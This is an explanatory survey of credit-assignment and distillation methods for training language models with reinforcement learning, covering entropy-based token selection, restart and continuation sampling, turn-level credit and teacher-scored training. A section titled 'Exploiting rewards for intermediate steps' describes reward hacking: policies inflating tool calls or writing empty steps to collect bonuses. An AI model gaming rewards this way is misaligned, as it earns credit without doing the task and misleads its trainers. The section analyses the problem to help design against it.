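Tokens that receive equal credit can still change in probability by different amounts. In a softmax, credit changes the chosen token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The same credit therefore changes the score of a token chosen with probability 0.5 by 500 times as much as that of a token chosen with probability 0.999. As a result, training on final answers mainly affects the policy at positions where no token has a probability close to 1.

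Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this indecision by the entropy of the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where p is the probability of each token in the vocabulary at position t. This is uncertainty about what the policy will write, not about whether its answer will be correct. In over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems, half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. High-entropy tokens were often words that begin a new line of reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" or "wait". Low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

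To test whether the uncertain tokens act as forks in the reasoning, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Lowering it at uncertain tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at uncertain tokens worked much better than raising it at other tokens, where the added randomness could produce nonsense.

They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but updated the policy only at the highest-entropy 20% of tokens. The table gives the percentage-point difference from training on all tokens.

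| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +7.71 | +11.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.21 | +4.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | About equal | About equal |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens led to much lower performance. Using the top 10% or 50% also worked less well than using the top 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that including confident tokens reduces exploration, and that larger models have more capacity to benefit from exploration. Training mostly kept the forks where they were. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after.

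Leaving out confident tokens has little effect partly because these tokens contribute little to the gradient. The gains in the larger models need another explanation, such as exploration. These gains are also less certain than they appear from the decimals, because each AIME set has 30 problems, so 11 points correspond to about three problems.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which tokens deserve credit. In the word problem, step 3 could have the highest entropy in the solution because it has dozens of equally likely wordings, even though the choice of wording doesn't affect the answer. If a model assigns 99% probability to a wrong formula, the entropy is only about 0.06 at the token where the solution goes wrong, so training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy would skip it.

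## Measuring which step or turn mattered, 2024 to 2026

Entropy shows where a model was undecided, but not whether its choice changed the result. From 2024, several research groups tried to measure the effect of a choice more directly, first for steps in mathematical solutions and later for turns taken by agents.

### Why one final reward says less in longer tasks

A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit of information, however long the episode is. In the word problem, that bit covered four steps. The software-engineering set-up cited in Zhang's survey has about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, so the result provides at most 0.016 bits per turn on average. Agent runs often total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

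GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same credit, so turns that made no difference add noise to the update. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. This holds if noise is measured as variance and only one turn matters. The standard deviation of the noise is then ten times larger, and averaging it back down takes 100 times as many episodes.

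### Sampling continuations from an intermediate point

A language model can continue a text from any point, so training can measure the value of an unfinished answer instead of relying on a critic. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with such measurements. From a point t in the answer, the policy writes K continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value:

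$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Math-Shepherd used continuations to label training data for a reward model, whereas VinePPO uses them during the policy's own training.

Zhang's survey gives the credit at point t as the final reward minus this estimate, which is how PPO assigns credit at λ = 1. Subtracting each estimate from the next one, as temporal-difference learning does, would isolate what each step changed.

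Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18. In the word problem, the rise of 0.4 at step 2 then has a standard error of about 0.21, and the credit for step 3, which does nothing, is typically off by about 0.15 in either direction. These errors average out over many answers, but a critic's errors may not.

The extra computation is large. An answer with 10 intermediate points and 8 continuations from each needs 80 extra rollouts. If the points are evenly spaced, the average continuation covers half the answer, so the 80 rollouts take about as much computation as 40 complete answers. A group of eight answers would need 640 extra rollouts.

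*VinePPO* reports better results than PPO and other baselines on MATH and GSM8K in as little as a third of the training time. The method also reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that its policy generalized better to new problems. *SSVPO*, a later step-level method, reports better results than GRPO and VinePPO across seven benchmarks.

For agents, the compute required grows quickly. Eight continuations from each of 64 turns would mean 512 partial episodes, or more than 30 million tokens for one 131,000-token episode. Each continuation would also need a copy of the environment as it was at the turn where the continuation starts.

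### Returning to one chosen point

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, spend the computation on one point instead of many. Their method, SRPO, works as follows:

1. The policy answers a question until it produces a wrong answer, written as a sequence of separate thoughts.
2. The same policy rereads that answer and picks out the first faulty thought.
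3. Training keeps the text before that thought and samples four continuations from there.
4. It also samples four complete answers from the question, as GRPO would.

Each continuation gets a GRPO advantage computed within its own group of four and applied only to the new text. Each question uses eight rollouts, as in the GRPO baseline, plus the discarded wrong answer and the search for its error.

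Where training restarts matters a great deal. Suppose the wrong answer to the word problem used the flawed method. If training restarts just before the choice of method, each continuation succeeds with probability 0.5, and 88% of groups contain both successes and failures. If it restarts just after, the probability is 0.1, and only 34% of groups contain both. The other groups provide no advantage to learn from, and training on the successes that do occur rewards lucky calculations.

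Samanta and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised algorithm that can recognise the points where a clearly better action exists. If these points are a fraction p of those the policy visits, restarting only from them multiplies the number of samples needed by p². Their coding answers averaged about 17 thoughts, so if only one thought is worth revisiting, the number of samples falls about 289-fold.

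The real policy finds errors less reliably. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to check where the errors began and found that about half of the chosen restart points came before the first error. At least one of four continuations succeeded from 28.7% of these points, compared with 16.3% of the points that came too late.

SRPO had the best result on 7 of 10 tests with a 14-billion-parameter model and on 6 of 10 with a 7-billion-parameter model. On materials-science questions, the larger model scored 39.3% after SRPO and 29.4% after GRPO. Both methods trained on olympiad mathematics, but neither raised the larger model's score on new olympiad problems, which was 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. The evidence from programming problems is more direct, because SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO. Restarting at a random thought did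 about as well as GRPO in both settings, so the benefit came from choosing an informative point to restart from.

### Comparing episodes that pass through the same state

Agents that attempt the same task several times often reach the same situation without any deliberate restart. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which uses these coincidences. As *State2State* (2026) describes it, the credit for an action has two parts:

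$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega\,A^S(a_t)$$

The first part compares the whole episode τ with other attempts at the task, as in GRPO. The second part, weighted by ω, compares the action with other actions taken in the same state. *STAPO* (2026) defines the comparison group as all actions taken from that state, each paired with the reward collected from that step on.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to put away a clean mug, and three of those attempts reach the sink with a dirty mug. In two of the three, the agent washes the mug and succeeds, for a reward of 1. In the other, it puts the mug away dirty and fails, for a reward of 0. The average reward from that state is 0.67, so washing gets +0.33 and putting the mug away dirty gets −0.67, before any rescaling.

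GiGPO needs no extra rollouts but relies on repeated states. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, over 65% of states recurred across episodes. Each task had only eight attempts, yet early in training over 20% of the groups contained ten or more actions, so some agents must have returned to the same state within a single attempt.

The table shows success rates in percent from three sources. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures come from GiGPO's own paper. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the Sokoban and ScienceWorld comparisons in *VETTA*, and Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the BrowseComp-Plus comparison in *TRACE*. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents.

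| Task | Model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, a simulated shop | 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 3 billion | 28.7 | 63.8 |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 7 billion | 38.1 | 40.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion | 30.0 | 27.7 |
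| BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion | 36.4 | 33.0 |

GiGPO did much better in worlds with few possible states and slightly worse in search. It may have done worse in search because two searches rarely produce the same text, which leaves little to compare, but differences of two or three points between single training runs may also be chance.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that states with the same summary can also differ in how much progress came before them. For example, two agents may stand at the same cupboard when only one of them has already washed the mug. If both open the cupboard and only that agent succeeds, the difference in credit for opening it reflects the earlier washing.

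### Scoring a turn by what it reveals about the answer

TRACE, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, needs neither restarts nor repeated states. It measures whether each tool call makes the correct answer easier to predict. After turn k, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript and computes the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. Let d_k be the negative of that average plus a small constant, so that a smaller d_k means a more predictable answer. The credit for the next turn is

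$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A turn that halves d, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, earns 0.69 whatever the starting value. A fall of the same size from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. In one comparison by Tao and colleagues, the score on BrowseComp-Plus was 30.0% without turn credit, 32.4% with raw changes in log-probability and 35.5% with this ratio.

A search often returns only links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If opening a page halves d and the other turns change nothing, the turn that opens the page gets 0.28 and the search before it gets 0.23. If the agent wastes a turn between the two, the wasted turn gets 0.23 and the search gets only 0.18, so within this short window credit again depends on how close a turn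 is to the useful one, whether or not it helped. A longer window reduced accuracy to 28.9%, below the result with no turn credit.

TRACE adds this credit, with a small weight, to the GRPO advantage. It raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from GRPO's 30.0% to 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 36.4% to 42.6% with a 30-billion-parameter one. It requires a pass of the frozen model over each transcript, but no extra rollouts. The method needs a short, known answer, so it suits search questions better than open-ended tasks such as writing software.

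Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar measure to reasoning steps. Here informativeness is the rise in ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step k, as computed by the policy in training. A step earns credit only if it raises this score above its previous maximum:

$$g_k = \max\Big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

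Suppose the score starts at −2.0 and moves to −1.2, −1.8 and −1.1. The three steps earn 0.8, 0 and 0.1, for a total of 0.9. If every rise counted, the total would be 1.5, and a policy could earn more by making the answer less predictable and then more predictable again.

The scoring increased training time by about 7% in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model. The full method beat GRPO by 2.2 to 11.0 percentage points on eight tests, with one training run each. However, it also trained the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which the GRPO baseline did not do. In a separate test of transfer to new image-and-text tasks, the version without this imitation averaged 53.0%, compared with 54.2% for training that rewarded only final answers and format.

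The method also gives all the reasoning tokens in an answer the same credit. Wang and colleagues add up each answer's step scores and compare the totals within a group of answers to set that credit. On text tasks, a variant that divided the total among individual steps averaged 64.4%, compared with 64.9% for uniform credit, but the difference is too small to mean much in single runs.

### Turn-level and token-level credit together

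An agent's turn may contain hundreds of tokens, so knowing which turn mattered still leaves a credit assignment problem inside it. VETTA trains one critic with two outputs, one for the value before each turn and one for the value before each token. It combines their advantages as

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\big)$$

for token j of turn k, where the bar marks the average over that turn. Subtracting the average keeps the turn's overall credit unchanged, so the token part only redistributes credit among the words.

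Chen and colleagues show this for a successful ALFWorld episode in which the agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. The reward for success is 10, and α is 1.

| Turn | Turn advantage | Word | Token adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the desk | 1.494 | – | – | – |
| Pick up the book | 2.348 | take | +0.180 | 2.528 |
| Pick up the book | 2.348 | from | −0.695 | 1.653 |
| Use the lamp | 1.875 | desklamp | +0.421 | 2.296 |
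| Use the lamp | 1.875 | 1 (the lamp's number) | +0.441 | 2.316 |

The middle turn gets the most credit, although the reward arrives at the last turn. Words that name the action and its object get more credit than "from".

The token figures are weaker evidence than they look. Here, every token in a turn has the same reward ahead of it, so subtracting the turn's average cancels that reward and leaves the critic's average estimate over the turn minus its estimate just before the token. The +0.421 for "desklamp" means that the critic's reward estimate just before that word was 0.421 below its average for the turn. Chen and colleagues state that this doesn't identify the effect of replacing the word with another.

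VETTA needs a critic but no extra rollouts. A critic with only the first two of the base model's 28 layers was enough, and took up about 4% of each training step instead of about 26%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. A method that uses only turn-level advantages reached 94.3%, so most of that gain is available without token credit. The best value of the weight α varied by task. With the smaller model, raising α from 1 to 3 lowered success on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8% but raised it on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8%.

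*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates tokens more crudely. In Sokoban, 4% of a 3-billion-parameter model's output was commands to the environment, and the rest was reasoning. The method gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more to commands where a frozen model is uncertain. It improved on GRPO by an average of 34.6 percentage points across the paper's environments, without extra running time. Part of the gain came from stability, because GRPO's success rate often fell after its peak. The results don't show that reasoning was unimportant, since it determines which command the model writes.

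### When a comparison identifies an effect

These methods all produce numbers called credit, but Zhang's survey distinguishes between measuring an action's effect and predicting success. The effect of action a compared with an alternative a′ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the action}\big]$$

Zhang's first proposition is that a direct experiment gives an unbiased estimate of Δ. The experimenter restores the exact state before the action, tries each of the two actions, lets the same policy continue under the same conditions, and averages the difference in reward. The value of Δ depends on what the action is compared with. In the word problem, choosing the sound method is worth +0.8 compared with the flawed one and +0.4 compared with the policy's average choice.

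The second proposition shows how badly text logs can fail. Suppose a hidden setting, equally likely to be 1 or 0, determines whether an agent uses tool 1 or tool 0. The log shows the same text before every choice, and every episode succeeds with a reward of 1. The last two columns give the reward that the unused tool would have earned in two possible worlds.

| Hidden setting | Tool used | Reward in the log | Unused tool, world A | Unused tool, world B |
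|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, tool 1 would always succeed and tool 0 would succeed half the time, so using tool 1 has an effect of +0.5. In world B, the success rates are swapped and the effect is −0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data is enough to determine even the sign of the effect.

Researchers can use a log to identify an action's effect if nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of action and the result, and if both actions sometimes occur in the same state. The example meets neither condition.

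Restoring the state is fairly easy for a model that only writes text, because the text so far contains nearly all of it. Rereading the text can still give slightly different results from resuming the original computation, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure that noise. An agent's state may also include files, login sessions and websites that change, and restoring those requires a snapshot of the environment.

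Applied to the methods above, the distinction gives the following.

| Method | What it compares | What the credit measures |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Continuations from the same text | Effect of a step, with sampling noise |
| SRPO | Continuations from the same text | Effect of a whole continuation, not of each step in it |
| GiGPO | Logged actions from matching states | An effect only if the match hides nothing relevant |
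| TRACE and stepwise information gain | Predictability of the answer before and after | A model's prediction of progress |
| VETTA | Estimates by a learned critic | A prediction of reward |

Credit in the last two rows can still train a policy well, as VETTA's results show. Zhang argues that good training results don't make a prediction a measured effect.

### Exploiting rewards for intermediate steps

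A policy can exploit the gap between prediction and effect. A fixed bonus for tool calls is the simplest example. In the search tasks used for TRACE, an agent could make up to 60 calls. If a correct answer earned 1 and each call earned 0.1, 60 pointless searches would earn 6, while a correct answer after five searches would earn 1.5. The policy would learn to keep searching, much as the model trained by Gao and colleagues learned to write empty reasoning steps.

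TRACE avoids this loophole because its one-turn credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of d at the start to d at the end. Turns that reveal nothing therefore add nothing, although averaging over three turns makes the cancellation inexact. But unlike potential-based shaping, TRACE doesn't subtract the remaining potential at the end, so an agent that finds the evidence and then answers wrongly keeps its turn credit, and only the final-answer reward counts against it. When Tao and colleagues increased the weight of turn credit, accuracy rose to 35.6% and then fell to 31.1%. They suggest that at high weights, training emphasized making the answer predictable more than giving it.

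Wang and colleagues' stepwise method has a similar weakness. A mathematically invalid step earns credit if it makes the correct answer more likely, and a longer solution has more chances to set a new maximum by luck. The method relies on length limits and final-answer rewards to contain these problems.

Designers can also pair each bonus with an equal penalty, which was the fix for the bicycle that went in circles. One version of the Sokoban environment in Chen and colleagues' experiments gives a reward of 1 when a box enters a target and subtracts 1 when it leaves, so pushing a box in and out yields no net bonus. It also subtracts 0.1 per step. Switching to this version from one that rewards only completion raised GRPO's success rate from 28.7% to 60.9% but lowered GiGPO's from 63.8% to 47.7%. With only one box on the board, the bonus comes at the moment of success, so the main addition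 is the penalty per step. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the change helped one method and hurt the other.

Repetitive behaviour alone doesn't prove that an agent is exploiting an intermediate reward. Zhang describes an "echo trap" in which agents with only one score per episode also settled into repetition, because the credit assigned to their actions was too noisy to distinguish productive ones from redundant ones.

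## Feedback on every token from a teacher model, 2025 to 2026

A pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit of information on average, and usually less. If 1% of attempts at a problem succeed, a success carries 6.6 bits but a failure carries only 0.015, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. A teacher, a language model that already does the task well, can instead score every token.

### Bits per episode

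The blog post *bits per sample* splits training efficiency into two factors, samples per unit of computation and bits per sample. Reinforcement learning usually does worse than supervised learning on both, because each result requires a long rollout and provides little information.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company published in September 2025, derives a limit on the second factor. In a policy gradient update, the gradient of the log-probability depends only on what the policy wrote, so all the information about the reward comes through the advantage:

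$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

Here G is the update, R is the unknown reward function and H(Adv) is the entropy of the advantage. If one advantage applies to the whole episode and can take B values, the episode provides at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, regardless of the episode's length. At one bit per answer, the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero generated in training provided at most 5.3 million bits.

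The company tested the idea with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. On mathematics problems, adding 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as training all the weights. The company estimated that this training provided at most 320,000 bits. The result fits the bound, but it shows only that a small change to the model was enough, not how many bits the model absorbed.

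The bound may apply only to policy gradient methods, because an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could get more information from each episode. It is also only an upper limit, since a policy that never succeeds has an advantage of zero every time and learns nothing.

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasted this fixed number of bits per episode with training on a teacher's scores, where the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The bits from a teacher are about the teacher's preferences, however, while those in reinforcement learning are about the reward function. Suppose the student writes the formula at step 3 of the word problem in one of 16 equally likely layouts, and the teacher always uses the same one. Learning the teacher's layout takes 4 bits, more than the outcome could ever provide, but doesn't help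 the student reach the right answer.

LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that training a student on a teacher's scores alone, with no reward for the task, made it reason more briefly, like the teacher, and left its performance about the same. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling, given how few bits it seems to provide. Part of the explanation may be that all of those bits are about whether the model succeeded at the task.

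### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In the older, off-policy form, the student imitates texts the teacher wrote, so it learns only in situations the teacher reaches. If the student then makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its text drifts further from anything in its training.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself:

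1. The student answers a prompt, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher processes this answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
3. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A policy gradient update applies these advantages to the student.

On average, this reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

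$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. The divergence is called "reverse" because it is averaged using the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. A student can reduce it by concentrating on one continuation to which the teacher assigns high probability, whereas the forward divergence would penalise the student for leaving out other continuations that are likely under the teacher.

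Suppose a single token at step 2 of the word problem determines the method. The student chooses each of the two methods with probability 0.5, and the teacher chooses the sound one with probability 0.9. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | 0.75 |
| Flawed method | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | 0.25 |

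The reverse KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51. One gradient step of size 1, averaged over both choices, lowers it to 0.09. The flawed method gets −1.61 even when it leads to the right answer, because the calculation doesn't use the outcome.

Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor to zero, so a token's credit depends only on that token, not on the text after it. Training can therefore also use unfinished answers. The company acknowledges that a positive discount would be more correct mathematically, but found that it didn't improve performance.

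In one of the company's examples, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The largest penalties fell earlier in the response, on the tokens that began the misguided phrases, which resemble the high-entropy forks described above. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. A recency rule would have placed most of the feedback at the end.

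Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns a high probability. Whether that behaviour is right for the task still depends on the teacher.

### How much computation it saves

Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of further training a model already trained to imitate a teacher's texts. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the figures. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

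| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the time, though this leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version, which raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 60%, reached by imitation, to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from earlier progress with imitation, the company estimates that further imitation would have needed 9 times as much computation to reach 70%, or 30 times if the teacher first had to write the texts. The company took the reinforcement learning result from the Qwen team.

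A more direct comparison used the same base model throughout. The company trained it on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

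However, this teacher existed only because reinforcement learning had found a good way to solve the problems. The company suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on that search. Distillation can skip the search if someone else has already done it, so the saving doesn't mean token-level feedback could have replaced the outcome rewards.

Other groups have confirmed parts of this. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* reports that the company had also found on-policy distillation better than off-policy in earlier work. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, obtained large gains with some student-teacher pairs and none with others.

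### The same model as its own teacher

For the strongest models, no better teacher may be available. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, therefore use one model in both roles. Their method, SDPO, relies on written feedback, such as an error message reporting a division by zero on line 73. The model answers a question, then processes its own answer again with the feedback in its prompt. The credit for any token v at position t is

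$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, f the feedback and y_{<t} the answer up to that point. A token gets positive credit if the feedback makes it more likely.

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." On the second pass, the token probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range. The credit therefore goes to the few tokens responsible, even though the feedback comes after the whole answer.

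The formula resembles the logarithm of the hindsight ratio, with the feedback in place of the outcome. But in SDPO the prompt also asks for a correct solution, and the numerator is a language model's guess at what it should have written, with no guarantee that the guess is right.

If the environment reports only success or failure, SDPO gives the teacher a successful answer to the same question from the current batch. SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO. After five hours of training, GRPO was still ahead in biology with both models tested and in tool use with one of them.

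SDPO used error messages and failed tests as feedback. It scored 48.8% on 131 programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final score. Training and the final evaluation used the same problems, although the evaluation included checks that were absent from training, so the result gives little evidence about performance on new kinds of problem.

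SDPO's feedback is more informative than GRPO's, and it assigns credit more precisely. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's credits over each answer and gave every token that average. This version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even without information about which tokens were at fault. Assigning separate credits to up to 100 possible tokens at each position improved the results further.

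They also varied what the teacher received:

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful answer by the student | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed answer | 44.5% |

Giving the teacher the failed answer made it more likely to repeat that answer and reduced the variety of what the student tried. Hindsight credit based on future states had a similar weakness.

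Written feedback can also help a model before its first success. On programming questions that the starting model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts, training on the feedback from each failure needed only a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to be equally likely to find a solution.

Weak models benefit less because they are worse at recognising their own mistakes. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. SDPO's credits can also be biased, as a critic's can. A weighted average of SDPO's and GRPO's credits worked much better than SDPO alone with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse with an 8-billion-parameter one.

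### When the teacher has seen the solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that SDPO harmed performance on mathematics. When the teacher's prompt contained a full solution, the AIME 2024 performance of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell by about 40%. GRPO raised the same model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

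They traced the damage to how a model writes when it has the solution in its prompt. On 100 fairly hard problems, they counted occurrences of ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
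| A solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The best-informed version was nearly always right and rarely expressed doubt. A student that learns to write like this becomes more confident without having the solution that justified the confidence, so it may stick with a wrong approach.

Imitation had the same effect. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in the prompt, its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, compared with 51.0% after fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without the solution. When they penalised the ten words during GRPO training, answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the harm.

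*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar effect in another 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers without expressions of uncertainty lowered its AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 6.7%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving about four to about two.

Information about the right answer can make a teacher more accurate but its feedback less useful. When Kim and colleagues gave the teacher less information by removing the reasoning from the solution, the student's performance fell less, though it still ended below its starting level. They measure the informativeness of the teacher's context by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, which does not account for whether the student could have reached the answer in the same way.

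They suggest that SDPO succeeded in chemistry because the data contained only six main types of problem, so a model needed little exploration. In mathematics, SDPO learned training sets of up to 128 problems quickly and with much shorter answers, but fell behind GRPO when the set had 512 problems. On new problems, it did worse than the untrained model at every training set size they tried.

The two studies also got different results from updating the teacher during training. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues got 50.6% when the teacher slowly improved with the student and 48.8% when it stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates made the damage in mathematics worse, because each more confident student became part of the next teacher.

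### Which released models used it

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a common way to combine specialist models. Training one model with reinforcement learning on several skills in turn tends to weaken the skills it learned earlier, so many developers train a separate copy for each skill and use the copies as teachers for a single student. These teachers are usually the same size as the student.

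The developers' reports confirm this for several models: *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes the older arrangement of a large teacher and a smaller student.

| Report | Teachers | Outcome reward during distillation |
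|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Specialists in different domains | Yes, by default |
| *GLM-5* | Models from earlier training stages | No, the teacher's score replaces it |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists | Not in the stated objective |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Five specialists | Not in the stated objective |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Twelve specialists | No |
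| *Motif 3* | Seven specialists | No, the developers switched grading off |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | The larger model Muse Spark | Combined with reinforcement learning |

Models that used only teachers' scores at this stage still depended heavily on outcome rewards, because many of those teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning. Meta's developers also found that reinforcement learning gave better results after distillation than directly after imitation.

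Two studies suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning make better teachers than models trained by imitation. In *Train4Merge* (2026), students recovered 138% of the gains of teachers trained by reinforcement learning and 85% of the gains of teachers trained by imitation. The students' average scores were close, at 60.0% and 59.0%, so the large gap in recovery probably means that the teachers trained by reinforcement learning had gained less to begin with. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student learned well from a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with two specialists trained by imitation.

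An earlier version of the student can serve as a teacher that preserves old skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on company documents, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the model kept the new knowledge. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method for all prompts outside the one skill its specialist taught. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA used the method for Nemotron 3 Ultra where no specialist was available.

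Hugging Face reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used self-distillation to train its model Composer 2.5. The teacher was the same model with a written hint about the desired behaviour in its prompt.

Developers differ on how much of the teacher's output to use. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the teacher's and student's full probability distributions at every position, because scores for single tokens give noisier updates. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student wrote worked about as well as comparing up to 64 candidate tokens. They used one small teacher, so their result may not carry over to a student with more than ten teachers.

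### Higher-scoring teachers that don't help

Li and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student two teachers with similar mathematics scores. One was a copy of the student after further reinforcement learning. The other was a model from the same family with 7 billion parameters and a slightly higher score. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher but learned nothing useful from the second.

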